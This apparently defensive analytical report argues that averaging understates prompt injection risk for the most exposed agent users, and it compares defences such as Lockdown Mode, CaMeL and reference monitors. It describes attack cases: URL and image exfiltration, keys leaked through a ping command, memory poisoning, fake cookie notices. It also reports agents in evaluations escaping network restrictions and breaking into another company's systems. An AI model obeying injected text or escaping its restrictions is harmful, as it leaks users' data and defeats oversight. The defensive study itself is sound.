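Defenders of probabilistic risk analysis have a reasonable reply. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) accept that terrorists, unlike nature, may adapt to defences, and they suggest adding game theory and other tools to address this. But they still call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator", in a passage that Brown and Cox quote. They argue that every probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst knows at the time. Barry Ezell added in a later letter that intelligence analysts already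 consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are right, but neither shows that estimates of attack probability are useless. The paper's example starts from success rates of 30% and 60%, and an analyst without those numbers could not have compared the two defences. The example does rule out putting a single fixed probability on the attacker's choice and planning as if it were settled.

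The reply is stronger for untargeted prompt injection than for terrorism. Terrorist attacks are rare, whereas a popular agent may encounter planted text often enough for its developer to measure the frequency and notice when it changes. Last year's figure is then a reasonable first guess for next year's. It is a much less reasonable guess for targeted attacks on a thousand privileged users. Brown and Cox cite an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, which found that simple models could score close to the target of 80% accuracy largely by predicting that current conditions would continue, but missed every new conflict. Similarly, a developer that has seen almost no targeted injections could forecast almost none for next year, and its forecasts would look very accurate until the first serious campaign.

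## The case for a safety standard set by the most exposed users

A developer could require its safety case to hold for the most exposed users as well as on average. On this view, a low average risk can't make up for an unacceptable risk to finance staff, just as a factory can't justify a deadly job by pointing out how safe its office workers are. Regulators of dangerous industries have similarly limited the risk to any one person for decades, and some also limit how often a single accident may kill many people.

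### Limits for individuals and limits for accidents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, describes three criteria regulators use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. An equity-based criterion gives everybody a minimum level of protection, usually by capping the risk to any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

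HSE found that none of the three approaches was adequate on its own. Capping individual risk can lead regulators to plan for highly unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best technology could force furniture makers to meet the cleanliness standards of a medicine factory.

HSE therefore combines them. Above an upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. Below a much lower limit, it usually asks for nothing more. Between the limits, it tolerates a risk if those responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable, which depends mostly on costs and benefits.

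The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. HSE also considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years.

A risk can break one kind of limit while meeting the other. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of its 5,000 neighbours, all equally at risk. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 400,000, far below the individual limit, but the accident is too likely under the limit for accidents that kill 50 people. A machine with a 1 in 500 chance each year of killing its only operator breaks the individual limit but could never kill 50 people. An agent's developer might need one limit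 for the loss to any single user and another for a single piece of hidden text that hijacks thousands of agents at once.

HSE has also dealt with a misleading average. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 members of the British public per year, below even the lower limit. But some landlords put their tenants at greater risk by not paying for simple safety checks. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks, and wrote that such concerns "override averaged numerical considerations".

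HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries do much better than those limits require. The approach has lasted, and HSE (2025) said it was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

### The representative person

To apply an individual limit, a regulator must decide whose risk to measure. HSE usually assesses a "hypothetical person" with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, because assessing everyone separately would be too much work. For a nuclear site, it uses three hypothetical people: a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the most affected local food, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release. Inspectors then check that real people fall within these profiles.

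The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie radiation rules in many countries, has a similar concept called the representative person. Its Publication 103 (2007) recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) per year from all planned sources combined, excluding medical treatment. Workers may receive up to 20 mSv per year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. For accidents and other exposures that may never happen, ICRP recommends keeping the annual risk of a fatal dose below 1 in 100,000 for the public and 1 in 5,000 for workers.

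ICRP also sets ceilings below the overall limit, called constraints, for individual sources, such as about 0.3 mSv per year for waste disposal. ICRP introduced constraints because methods that balance benefits and harms across a whole population can leave some people with far more than the average dose. Constraints also leave room for exposure from other sources. An executive who connects three agents to one mailbox has a similar problem, since each of the three developers could use up all of her acceptable risk.

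ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines the representative person as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed individuals, "excluding extreme habits". A consultation draft, ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), gave a numerical test under which a planned facility complies if a person drawn at random from the exposed population has less than about a 5% chance of exceeding the dose constraint. The representative individual should also represent at most the few tens of most exposed people. ICRP approved the final version, *Assessing dose of the representative person for the purpose of radiation protection*, in September 2005.

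The 5% test would be dangerous if a developer applied it to all of an agent's users. In the previous section's invented example, only 0.1% of users were privileged, so all the privileged users could exceed an acceptable loss and the agent would still pass. The restriction to a few tens of people would prevent this. Radiation doses also tend to vary less than losses from hijacked agents. According to the draft, people at the 95th percentile eat about three times the mean amount of many staple foods, whereas a privileged user in the example had an expected loss about 1,000 times the mean.

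### Dividing an agent's safety case by user group

The International Commission on Radiological Protection warns that a total radiation dose for a large population may "aggregate information inappropriately". It recommends asking who receives doses, when and where, then dividing people into groups with similar characteristics. An agent's developer can group its users in the same way.

Published work on AI safety cases offers a structure for the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It breaks the main claim into narrower claims about particular ways the model could cause harm, and supports each with test results. The template covers what a model could help an attacker do, so it doesn't divide users by how much they attract attackers. It is unclear whether any published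 safety case for an agent divides users this way.

To build such a case, a developer would first divide users by privilege, based on the permissions they have granted, and then by exposure, based on signs such as how much mail from strangers the agent reads and whether a public web page names the user. Each group needs to be narrow enough for its average to describe its members, but large enough to test. The groups can also change over time. HSE sometimes assesses a particular "slice of time" separately, and similarly, an executive may need stronger protection during merger talks than six months later.

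For each group, the developer would next state a claim, the attacker it assumes and the loss it considers acceptable. The hardest number to justify is how many attempts the attacker will make. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. Similarly, the developer should make at least one claim that doesn't depend on the number of attempts, such as a maximum loss if an injection succeeds. A payment limit that the bank enforces can support this claim, because it applies whatever the model does.

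Safety evidence has to come from tests that reflect the attacks the most exposed users face. Tests with generic hidden text are weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who knows the user's suppliers, so the testers need to know whatever the assumed attacker would know. The developer also needs evidence that the limits enforced outside the model work.

If a claim fails, the developer can restrict what the agent may do for that group or exclude the group from a feature. If the evidence is merely thin, the developer might keep the feature and monitor it closely, provided it can intervene before losses mount. Restricting a feature is usually easier before people depend on it. HSE makes a similar point about housing near chemical plants, where refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making existing ones safer.

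Here is a short safety case for a finance employee's email and payments agent. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Group | Accounts staff whose agents read suppliers' email and can pay invoices |
| Claims | Payments made because of prompt injection cost an employer at most $2,000 per employee per year on average, and at most $20,000 in any one incident |
| Assumed attacker | Knows the employee's name and one real supplier, has practised on the same agent, and makes 50 attempts a year |
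| Evidence about the model | Skilled testers with the same information make 1,500 attempts, and none succeeds |
| Evidence about the limits | The bank blocks the agent's payments once they reach $20,000 in any seven days, the agent cannot change suppliers' bank details, and an employee reviews all payments at least weekly |
| If a claim fails | Lower the payment limit, require approval for every payment, or withdraw payments from this group |
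| Monitoring | Reopen the case if any employee's agent meets more than 50 detected attempts in a year |

If the true success rate were 0.2%, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 1,500 attempts would fail. If the attempts are independent, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%. The expected annual loss is then at most 50 × 0.002 × $20,000, or $2,000, which just meets the first claim.

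Suppose three of the 1,500 attempts had succeeded. The observed success rate would be exactly 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.52%, for an expected loss of up to $5,200. Lowering the payment limit to $7,500 would bring that figure back down to about $1,950. The employee would have to approve more payments but could keep using the agent.

The figure of 50 attempts is a guess. If attackers made 500, the expected annual loss could reach $20,000 and the first claim would fail. The second would still hold, because it depends on the bank's limit and the weekly review. Neither claim covers secrets the agent might reveal from the mailbox, so the full case would need another claim about where the agent can send email.

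A developer also can't improve this case by adding ordinary users. If an agent with a million users gained another million who only asked it about train times, the average loss per user would roughly halve, but nobody in an accounts department would be safer. HSE keeps its hypothetical person's exposure fixed for a similar reason. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's exposure low by regularly replacing workers.

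### Attackers can move to the next group

The analogy with radiation is weakened because attackers seek out the most exposed users, which makes it harder to justify ignoring extreme cases. Someone who eats an extraordinary amount of local shellfish does not cause a power station to release more radiation, but a user who lets an agent make unlimited payments without approval may attract more attacks as soon as somebody finds out. A developer that excludes such users as unrepresentative may be leaving out the people attackers most want to find.

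Protecting one group may also put another at risk. Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts a year. Attempts on finance staff earn him $100 each on average and attempts on executives' assistants earn $60, so he attacks only finance staff and takes $1 million. The developer then makes attempts on finance staff one-tenth as likely to succeed, which cuts his average earnings there to $10 per attempt. He does better by switching to the assistants, from whom he takes $600,000. Total losses fall by only 40%, instead of the 90% they would have fallen if he had kept attacking finance staff, and the assistants, who had lost nothing before, now bear the losses.

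A safety case that assumed assistants face only weak attackers, because nobody had yet targeted them, would fail as soon as the developer protected finance staff and attackers looked for easier targets. The developer should ask what attacker each group would face if every more attractive group were well protected. Whenever it strengthens one group's defences, it should also review the safety case's claims about the other groups, as Brown and Cox's work on attackers who respond to defences would suggest. It is uncertain how far attackers would shift to other groups. Some would lack the contacts or knowledge to exploit a different group, while others would switch to another company's agent or give up.

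ICRP's Publication 103 says that engineers can often foresee accidents and estimate their probability, but that "malevolent events are less predictable and call for a specific approach". ICRP's 1990 recommendations gave no specific attention to measures against terrorism. Because prompt injection is deliberate, the practice of checking the most exposed group carries over to it better than the methods for estimating that group's risk.

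### Rating the attacker instead of the user

Security certification offers another way to specify the attacker. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators look for ways to break a product and assess what each requires in time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. These factors determine the *attack potential* an attacker would need, on a scale from basic to high. The evaluation shows what level of attacker the product can resist, and buyers with more to protect can insist on a higher level. Smart cards, for example, often have to resist attackers with high attack potential.

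A supporter of certification could argue that developers don't need to divide their users into groups, because they can have an agent rated against a stated attacker and let each buyer decide whether that is enough. Nobody would have to predict how often attacks will happen, and a bank probably knows more about its enemies than the agent's developer does. But a volunteer who maintains a popular software package may not think of herself as a target, and she may have no security team to tell her what rating she needs.

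Prompt injection is also awkward to assess under a scheme that rates the effort a successful attack takes. Suppose an agent resists 99.8% of attempts. An attacker will then need about 500 attempts on average to succeed. If software can write and send each one for five cents, the attack costs $25. If a competent amateur could do this in an afternoon on their own copy of the agent, evaluators would have little reason to give the agent a high rating. It might earn a better one if something outside the model stopped the attacker from making so many attempts.

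The Common Criteria factors are still useful for describing the assumed attacker. Testers can plan a test from "two weeks' preparation by an expert who knows the company's suppliers and has a copy of the agent", but "a sophisticated attacker" is too vague. A rating can't replace the rest of the case, though, because it doesn't measure how much a user would lose if the attacker succeeded.

### Could one extreme user block the product?

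The main objection to this standard is that it could keep a useful agent from millions of people because the agent is unsafe for a few. Some user will always have more money, more enemies and worse security habits than anyone the developer considered. HSE's warning about unrealistic worst cases applies here, because the cost of planning for them can be out of proportion to the benefits.

ICRP bases the limit on a small group so that one person's extreme habits don't set it. The 2005 draft also warns against choosing an extreme value for every variable. Suppose a developer plans for a user in the top 5% for each of three traits: payment limits, mail from strangers, and approving requests without reading them. If these traits are independent, only one user in 8,000 has all three. A village of 2,000 people would probably have no such person, so planning for one would be excessive. But an agent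 with a million users would have about 125, more than the few tens of people in ICRP's group. A combination of traits that a radiation engineer could safely ignore may therefore deserve its own group.

If the risk to one group is unacceptable, the developer can restrict the product for that group without withdrawing it from everyone. HSE describes British rules that barred people under 18 and women of reproductive capacity from certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture that could expose them to high levels of lead, but did not close the smelters. Similarly, a developer could turn off automatic payments for holders of very large cryptocurrency balances and leave the feature on for everyone else.

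The limits don't have to be equal either. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, and ICRP allows workers 20 times the dose. ICRP's guidance permits higher exposures where people benefit directly and receive information or training. A cryptocurrency trader who understands the danger could reasonably accept a larger expected loss than a clerk whose employer installed the agent for her. That argument applies only to losses the trader would bear himself, not to his clients' losses.

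Excluding people can also create risks. HSE warns that banning one solvent may lead people to use a more hazardous one. A finance director who can't use a well-tested agent might turn to a worse one, or ask an assistant to run the same agent under the assistant's name with the director's passwords. In the second case, the developer would see an ordinary user with few privileges, and its safety case would put the director in the wrong group.

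## Protecting a few users more strongly, or limiting every agent

A developer that wants to protect its most exposed users can give them a stricter version of the product or limit what every user's agent can do. OpenAI took the first approach in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, and Google and Apple already had similar programmes. A group of security researchers argued for the second approach in May 2026. Both rely on limits that still hold after an injection has fooled the model, so the disagreement is mostly about who should give up useful features.

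### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations such as large companies, universities and healthcare providers. OpenAI described it as an optional setting for "a small set of highly security-conscious users". On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The mode is meant only to stop an injection from sending a user's data to an attacker.

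Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page for ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's site, with the name of the company the user plans to buy added to the end of the address. Web servers normally record every address that visitors request, so the request gives the attacker the name even if no page exists at that address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The model may still follow the hidden instructions, but the request never reaches the attacker's server.

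Images can leak data in the same way, because a program has to request an image from its address before displaying it. Lockdown Mode therefore restricts images in ChatGPT's answers. It also turns off agent mode, file downloads, network access for code written in Canvas (an editing workspace), and deep research, in which ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a report. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, personal accounts also lose the finance and shopping features and any live connections to outside services that conflict with the mode's protections.

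In company workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps stay available and what ChatGPT may do in each one. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, and not to let ChatGPT make changes in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. Letting ChatGPT send email to any address reopens a route that the mode was meant to close. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although ChatGPT could still find secrets there that leak by another route.

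Some harms remain even with every app disabled. Hidden text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change an answer, so an executive might receive a contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause. OpenAI also warns that data might escape through unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. The mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

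Lockdown Mode therefore suits some high-risk users much better than others. It usefully protects an executive who wants to discuss a confidential document, but it does not restrict network access for a developer who works in Codex. Finance staff and cryptocurrency holders are safer mainly because ChatGPT can no longer act for them, which is closer to giving up the agent than to using it safely.

### Google's and Apple's programmes

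Google launched its Advanced Protection Program in late 2017 for people likely to face targeted attacks, such as journalists, campaign staff and IT administrators. Vumetric's *Google removes enrollment barrier for prospective Advanced Protection Program users* (2024) reports that new members needed two physical security keys until July 2024, when Google began accepting a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program* lists other protections, including deeper scans of Gmail and restrictions on third-party access to account data. In October 2026, Lee's *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (2026) announced new program features for Android phones.

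The restrictions on third parties matter more against prompt injection than the stronger logins do, because they could keep an untrusted agent out of the mailbox.

Apple introduced its own Lockdown Mode in 2022 as an "extreme" protection for the "very few" users worried about spyware, as Fortune (2022) reported. It blocks most message attachments and some web technologies, among other things. In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no device with the mode turned on that had been successfully attacked by mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments for surveillance. The headline of MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Apple did. Apple can count only detected attacks, and people who turn on the mode may also be more careful in other ways.

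On 3 November 2026, the security company Calif posted a video that appeared to show it breaking into an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) notes that five days later Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. According to BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, the user had to accept a malicious PDF, so this was not a "zero-click" attack, which needs no action from the victim. If the demonstration is genuine, Lockdown Mode can be bypassed, though a demonstration by researchers doesn't contradict Apple's statement about spyware.

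None of the three companies appears to have published how many people use its programme. These settings may therefore work well for the people who turn them on but not reach most of the people who need them.

### Users who don't know they are targets

In ITPro's *Why and how I enrolled in Google's Advanced Protection Program*, a man who had written about cybersecurity for decades says he never considered himself a prime target until shortly before he enrolled. An accounts clerk or a volunteer who maintains a software package is probably even less likely to turn on a setting described as unnecessary for most users.

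One reply is that the company can identify targets itself. Apple warns people it believes have been targeted by mercenary spyware and advises them to turn on Lockdown Mode. Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple* ("All iPhone users take note of an urgent warning from Apple") reports that Apple began sending a round of warnings to users in 99 countries on 30 October 2026, after an August round to users in 110. The October recipients included members of the German parliament and government, and a journalist who had already received two warnings that year.

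Recipients get these warnings only after an attack, and the warnings don't show whether it succeeded. Germany's federal cybersecurity office told recipients to assume their phones might be compromised. A similar warning about prompt injection could help a user prepare for the next attempt, but it would not bring back a document an agent had already sent.

An employer can act earlier by putting its whole finance department in Lockdown Mode, without asking each employee to assess the danger. This doesn't protect volunteers or private investors, but the agent's developer could recommend the mode, or turn it on by default, when they connect a cryptocurrency wallet or let the agent publish code.

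Who counts as high-risk can also change. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) describes criminals targeting ordinary users with spyware once reserved for government surveillance. Criminal attacks made up most of the detections in the security report it covers. If targeted injection also becomes cheap enough to use against ordinary users, a list of high-risk users could soon be out of date.

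### Losing the features they need most

A strict mode would protect the head of strategy by taking away some of her agent's access to email and documents, but that access is why she uses an agent. A journalist who turns on Apple's Lockdown Mode gives up less, because the phone still makes calls and sends messages.

OpenAI replies that people can use the mode all the time or only at particular moments. She could turn it on to discuss the merger and off to plan a holiday. That works if she always recognises which conversations are sensitive, and if nothing an attacker plants in one conversation carries over to another.

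Her company could also allow a few carefully chosen actions. OpenAI recommends limiting ChatGPT to changes that only people she trusts will see. Adding a meeting to an internal calendar would qualify, but accepting a stranger's conference invitation would not. She would then use the agent for internal work and answer outsiders herself. This seems a reasonable compromise for a large company, but a self-employed trader has no administrator to set it up.

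### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model can request any action, but separate software called a *reference monitor* checks each request against a policy before the action runs. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand the agent's permissions.

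The paper recommends three mechanisms:

- **Separating instructions from data** would prevent the model from treating text in an email as a command. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a language model. Agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find, such as documentation that explains how to use a piece of software.
- **Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access it needs for the current task. An agent that is summarising email doesn't need permission to send any.
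- **Information flow control** means labelling data by its source and sensitivity, then restricting where it can go. An agent that has read the merger plan might still be able to write to the head of strategy's colleagues, but not to a stranger.

The researchers examined eleven real attacks on agents, and in all of them information had flowed somewhere it shouldn't. In one, an attacker hid instructions in a code file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and include them in a `ping` command, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. The command looks up the other computer's address, and that lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

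In another attack, an injection in a document or web page saved instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker through invisible images. Lockdown Mode restricts images but does not restrict memory. If an attacker found another way to plant such instructions, a user who switches the mode on and off could be exposed in the next chat with it off.

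Critics of this approach argue that sufficiently capable agents will break out of any restrictions. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The paper argues that those restrictions had not followed its principles, because the shared service could make outside requests that no monitor had authorised. This is a fair reply, but the incident also shows how hard the principles are to apply, since one overlooked service undid the protection at one of the best-funded AI companies.

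Writing the policy is also difficult. "Handle anything routine" is clear enough for a human assistant, but a reference monitor needs exact rules about which files the agent may open and whom it may email. The developer could use another model to translate the request into rules, but nobody can yet guarantee that the rules will match what the user meant. The paper presents this as an open research problem.

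### How CaMeL would pay an invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies several of these ideas by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model plans the task without seeing any untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but cannot change the plan. Ordinary software called an interpreter carries out the plan.

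Suppose an accounts clerk asks her agent to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed this morning.

1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number.
3. The interpreter labels both values to show that they came from an outside email.
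4. Before paying, the interpreter checks the company's policy. The policy might require the account number to match the one on file for that supplier.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to send copies of recent contracts, the agent won't follow them, because the program has no step for sending contracts and the quarantined model can't add one. Foerster and colleagues call this *control flow integrity*, meaning that an attacker can't change which actions the plan contains or the conditions for taking them. But an attacker may still be able to change the values those actions use. If the hidden text includes a false account number, the quarantined model might return it, and the agent would then pay the thief unless the policy check blocked the payment.

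CaMeL is much less suited to the head of strategy's request to handle anything routine in her mail. The right actions depend on what the emails ask for, and the planning model can't read them. It could include a rule for likely cases, such as "if somebody asks for a document, find it and send it". The false conference invitation would then trigger that rule, and only the policy could stop the leak. Without the rule, a colleague's genuine request would go unanswered.

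Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a similar weakness, which they call *Branch Steering*, in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agent's plan included closing any cookie notice that appeared on a web page. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan correctly by clicking the notice, which took it to a site the attacker controlled.

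### What the limits cost

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes banking, messaging and travel bookings. They blame many of the failures on CaMeL treating all untrusted content as equally dangerous. The 67% is hard to interpret unless we know how many tasks the same agent would complete without CaMeL.

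*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for two other policies, using an agent built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. One policy restricts actions based on where their data came from. The other comes from FIDES, a design related to CaMeL that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced. This policy blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and blocks the release of confidential data to unauthorised recipients.

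| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's built-in defence | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Built-in defence and data-source policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Built-in defence and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The data-source policy lowers the agent's task completion rate by about 21 percentage points when nobody is attacking, but by only about 9 during an attack, because attacks also disrupt the less restricted agent's work. A user whose agent encounters many injections therefore loses less under this policy than a user whose agent encounters almost none. The FIDES policy lowers task completion far more in both conditions.

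Limits also reduce the performance of agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. They left out the policies that restrict data, so a version with stronger protection might complete even fewer tasks.

Defences may disrupt real work more than these tests suggest. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change more than AgentDojo's. With the defences that ran on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did undefended, and most of these defences blocked too much. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Setting up such a system also takes work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison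 partly because it needs policies written for each benchmark, and a company would likewise have to write policies for its own tools.

Google has adopted milder limits for everyone. From 1 February 2027, it plans to require outside agents to connect to Gmail, Drive and its other office products through its interfaces. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that these interfaces require the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or changing who can see a file. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which links Google's own Gemini agent can open, according to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*.

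Chrome's browsing agent has a separate model that can veto actions. Google Cloud calls it "partially inspired" by CaMeL and says it receives only a description of each proposed action. That gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it, but it is still a model and can make mistakes, so it can't provide the kind of guarantee that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires of a reference monitor.

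### Who should give up features?

A strict mode takes features away from a few high-risk users, while a general limit takes them away from everyone. The invented agent from the case against averaging has 1,000 privileged users among a million. Suppose strict limits would prevent every compromise but cost each user $20 a year in lost usefulness. Imposing them on everyone would prevent $317.5 million in losses at a cost of $20 million, for a net gain of $297.5 million. Imposing them only on privileged users would prevent $316.5 million in losses at a cost of $20,000.

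If every privileged user turns on the strict mode, it is therefore about $19 million better than limiting everyone. If fewer than about 94% do, limiting everyone is better. That threshold falls to about 37% if the limits cost each user $200 instead of $20. So cheap limits, such as restrictions on suspicious links, are good candidates for everyone. Expensive ones, such as turning off agent mode, are easier to justify for a small group, if most of that group will accept them.

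These totals leave out fairness. An ordinary user could reasonably object to losing features because someone else's agent can make large payments. But leaving protection optional may also be unfair to people who don't know they need it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users they are responsible for the agent's actions, so a clerk who had never heard of a safer setting might still be blamed for a stolen payment.

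Developers can avoid part of this dispute by attaching limits to actions instead of people. Tallam and Miller suggest a basic check when an agent only reads public or openly shared data. They would require a quick confirmation before an agent uses untrusted content to change something in the user's own files, and full checks and multi-factor approval for wire transfers, outgoing emails and other actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. A retiree who asks about train times would hardly notice these limits, while a finance employee would get the strongest protection without needing to know she was a target.

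She would also have to approve far more requests than the retiree. Tallam and Miller warn of *prompt fatigue*, in which people who see too many warnings approve requests without reading them. Their scheme reduces the total number of requests, but most of the remaining ones would go to the people whose approvals are most useful to an attacker.

### Do limits make the average safe to use?

Limits can greatly reduce losses, but the average can still be a poor guide to those losses. The next table applies three limits to the same invented agent, assuming that attackers don't change their behaviour. The "product" is again the average chance of compromise multiplied by the average loss from a compromise.

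| Limit | True mean loss | Product of the averages | True mean ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $317.52 | $3.94 | 81 |
| Every loss falls by 90% | $31.75 | $0.39 | 81 |
| No loss can exceed $20,000 | $13.66 | $1.24 | 11 |
| No loss can exceed $200 | $1.13 | $1.13 | 1 |

Cutting every loss by 90% saves a lot of money, but the product is still wrong by a factor of 81 because both figures fall in proportion. A $20,000 cap reduces the error because it affects only the largest losses. The error disappears only when privileged users can lose no more than anyone else. That would require a $200 cap, and finance staff could do very little with an agent limited to that amount.

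Companies would probably set different caps for different people. A finance director who pays $2 million in invoices each month can't work with a $20,000 cap, so her company would raise it. She would then have more to lose than her colleagues and be more attractive to attackers, which is how the averaging problem arose.

If a rule completely blocks every agent from opening live web addresses, each user's chance of losing data that way is zero, so the average doesn't hide a higher risk for some users. The remaining danger comes from false details in permitted actions, careless approvals and flaws in the software that enforces the rules. An attacker who studies one person is probably better able to exploit these than one who plants the same text everywhere, so the remaining risk could be even more concentrated among the most exposed users.

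Caps may also discourage attackers. If a thief gains whatever the victim loses, a first attempt on a privileged user in the example is worth $2,500 on average, but only $100 with the $20,000 cap. If each attempt costs $200 to prepare, the thief should give up. A cap on payments would not deter a spy who wants the head of strategy's merger plan, because it doesn't make the plan less valuable. One leaked copy is enough, so her company needs to know how often its rules would fail to stop the document from leaking.

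## Whom attackers choose: evidence from phishing, payment fraud and prompt injection

A separate safety standard for finance staff or executives is much easier to justify if attackers single them out. Public records of prompt injection attacks are still limited, but attackers have sent deceptive emails for decades, and researchers have measured who receives them. This evidence shows whom attackers can find and consider worth deceiving, but not whether attackers would target the same people's agents.

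### Who receives ordinary phishing

In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails sent to consumer Gmail accounts between April and August 2020. These emails reached an average of 17 million users each week. The median phishing target got one phishing email in a week. About 10% of phishing targets got at least five in a week, while 25% of malware targets got at least five malware emails.

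The researchers compared users who received at least one such email in a given week with a random sample of users who received none. For each week, they estimated how much each characteristic changed a user's odds of being a target (the chance of receiving an attack divided by the chance of not receiving one), holding the others fixed. The next table gives some results.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Average odds ratio | Standard deviation between weeks |
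|---|---|---|---|
| Address exposed in a data breach | Not exposed | 5.20 | 4.43 |
| Very active account | Inactive account | 5.18 | 1.68 |
| Account recovery method set up | None set up | 2.34 | 0.32 |
| Aged 55–64 | Aged 18–24 | 1.64 | 0.43 |
| Two-factor authentication | Password only | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| Uses only a mobile device | Uses several types of device | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The figure for data breaches is the least stable. Its standard deviation is almost as large as its average, and it was higher in weeks when phishing dominated than in weeks when malware did. Simoiu and colleagues think attackers harvest addresses from leaked data. That would be an easy way to find people to write to, but a leaked address doesn't show that its owner is rich. The figure for very active accounts partly reflects the difference between accounts that people use and accounts they have abandoned. One would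 expect both results from Herley's Carl, who writes to everybody he can reach.

Wealth may make people more likely to be attacked, but the evidence is weak. People whose only device is a phone tend to be poorer, and they had somewhat lower odds of receiving an attack. But the researchers note that these people may also have signed up for fewer online services, which would make their addresses harder to find.

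Users with two-factor authentication had only about a third higher odds of receiving an attack than users without it. The difference should have been much larger if the people most at risk were protecting themselves, and Simoiu and colleagues infer that many of them had not turned it on. This result is relevant to other optional protections, such as Lockdown Mode.

Differences of this size would not make an average very misleading. If no user were more than five times as likely as the average user to be compromised, multiplying the average chance of compromise by the average loss could understate the mean loss by at most a factor of five. In the invented example with 200 attempts on each privileged user, it understated the mean loss by a factor of 81.

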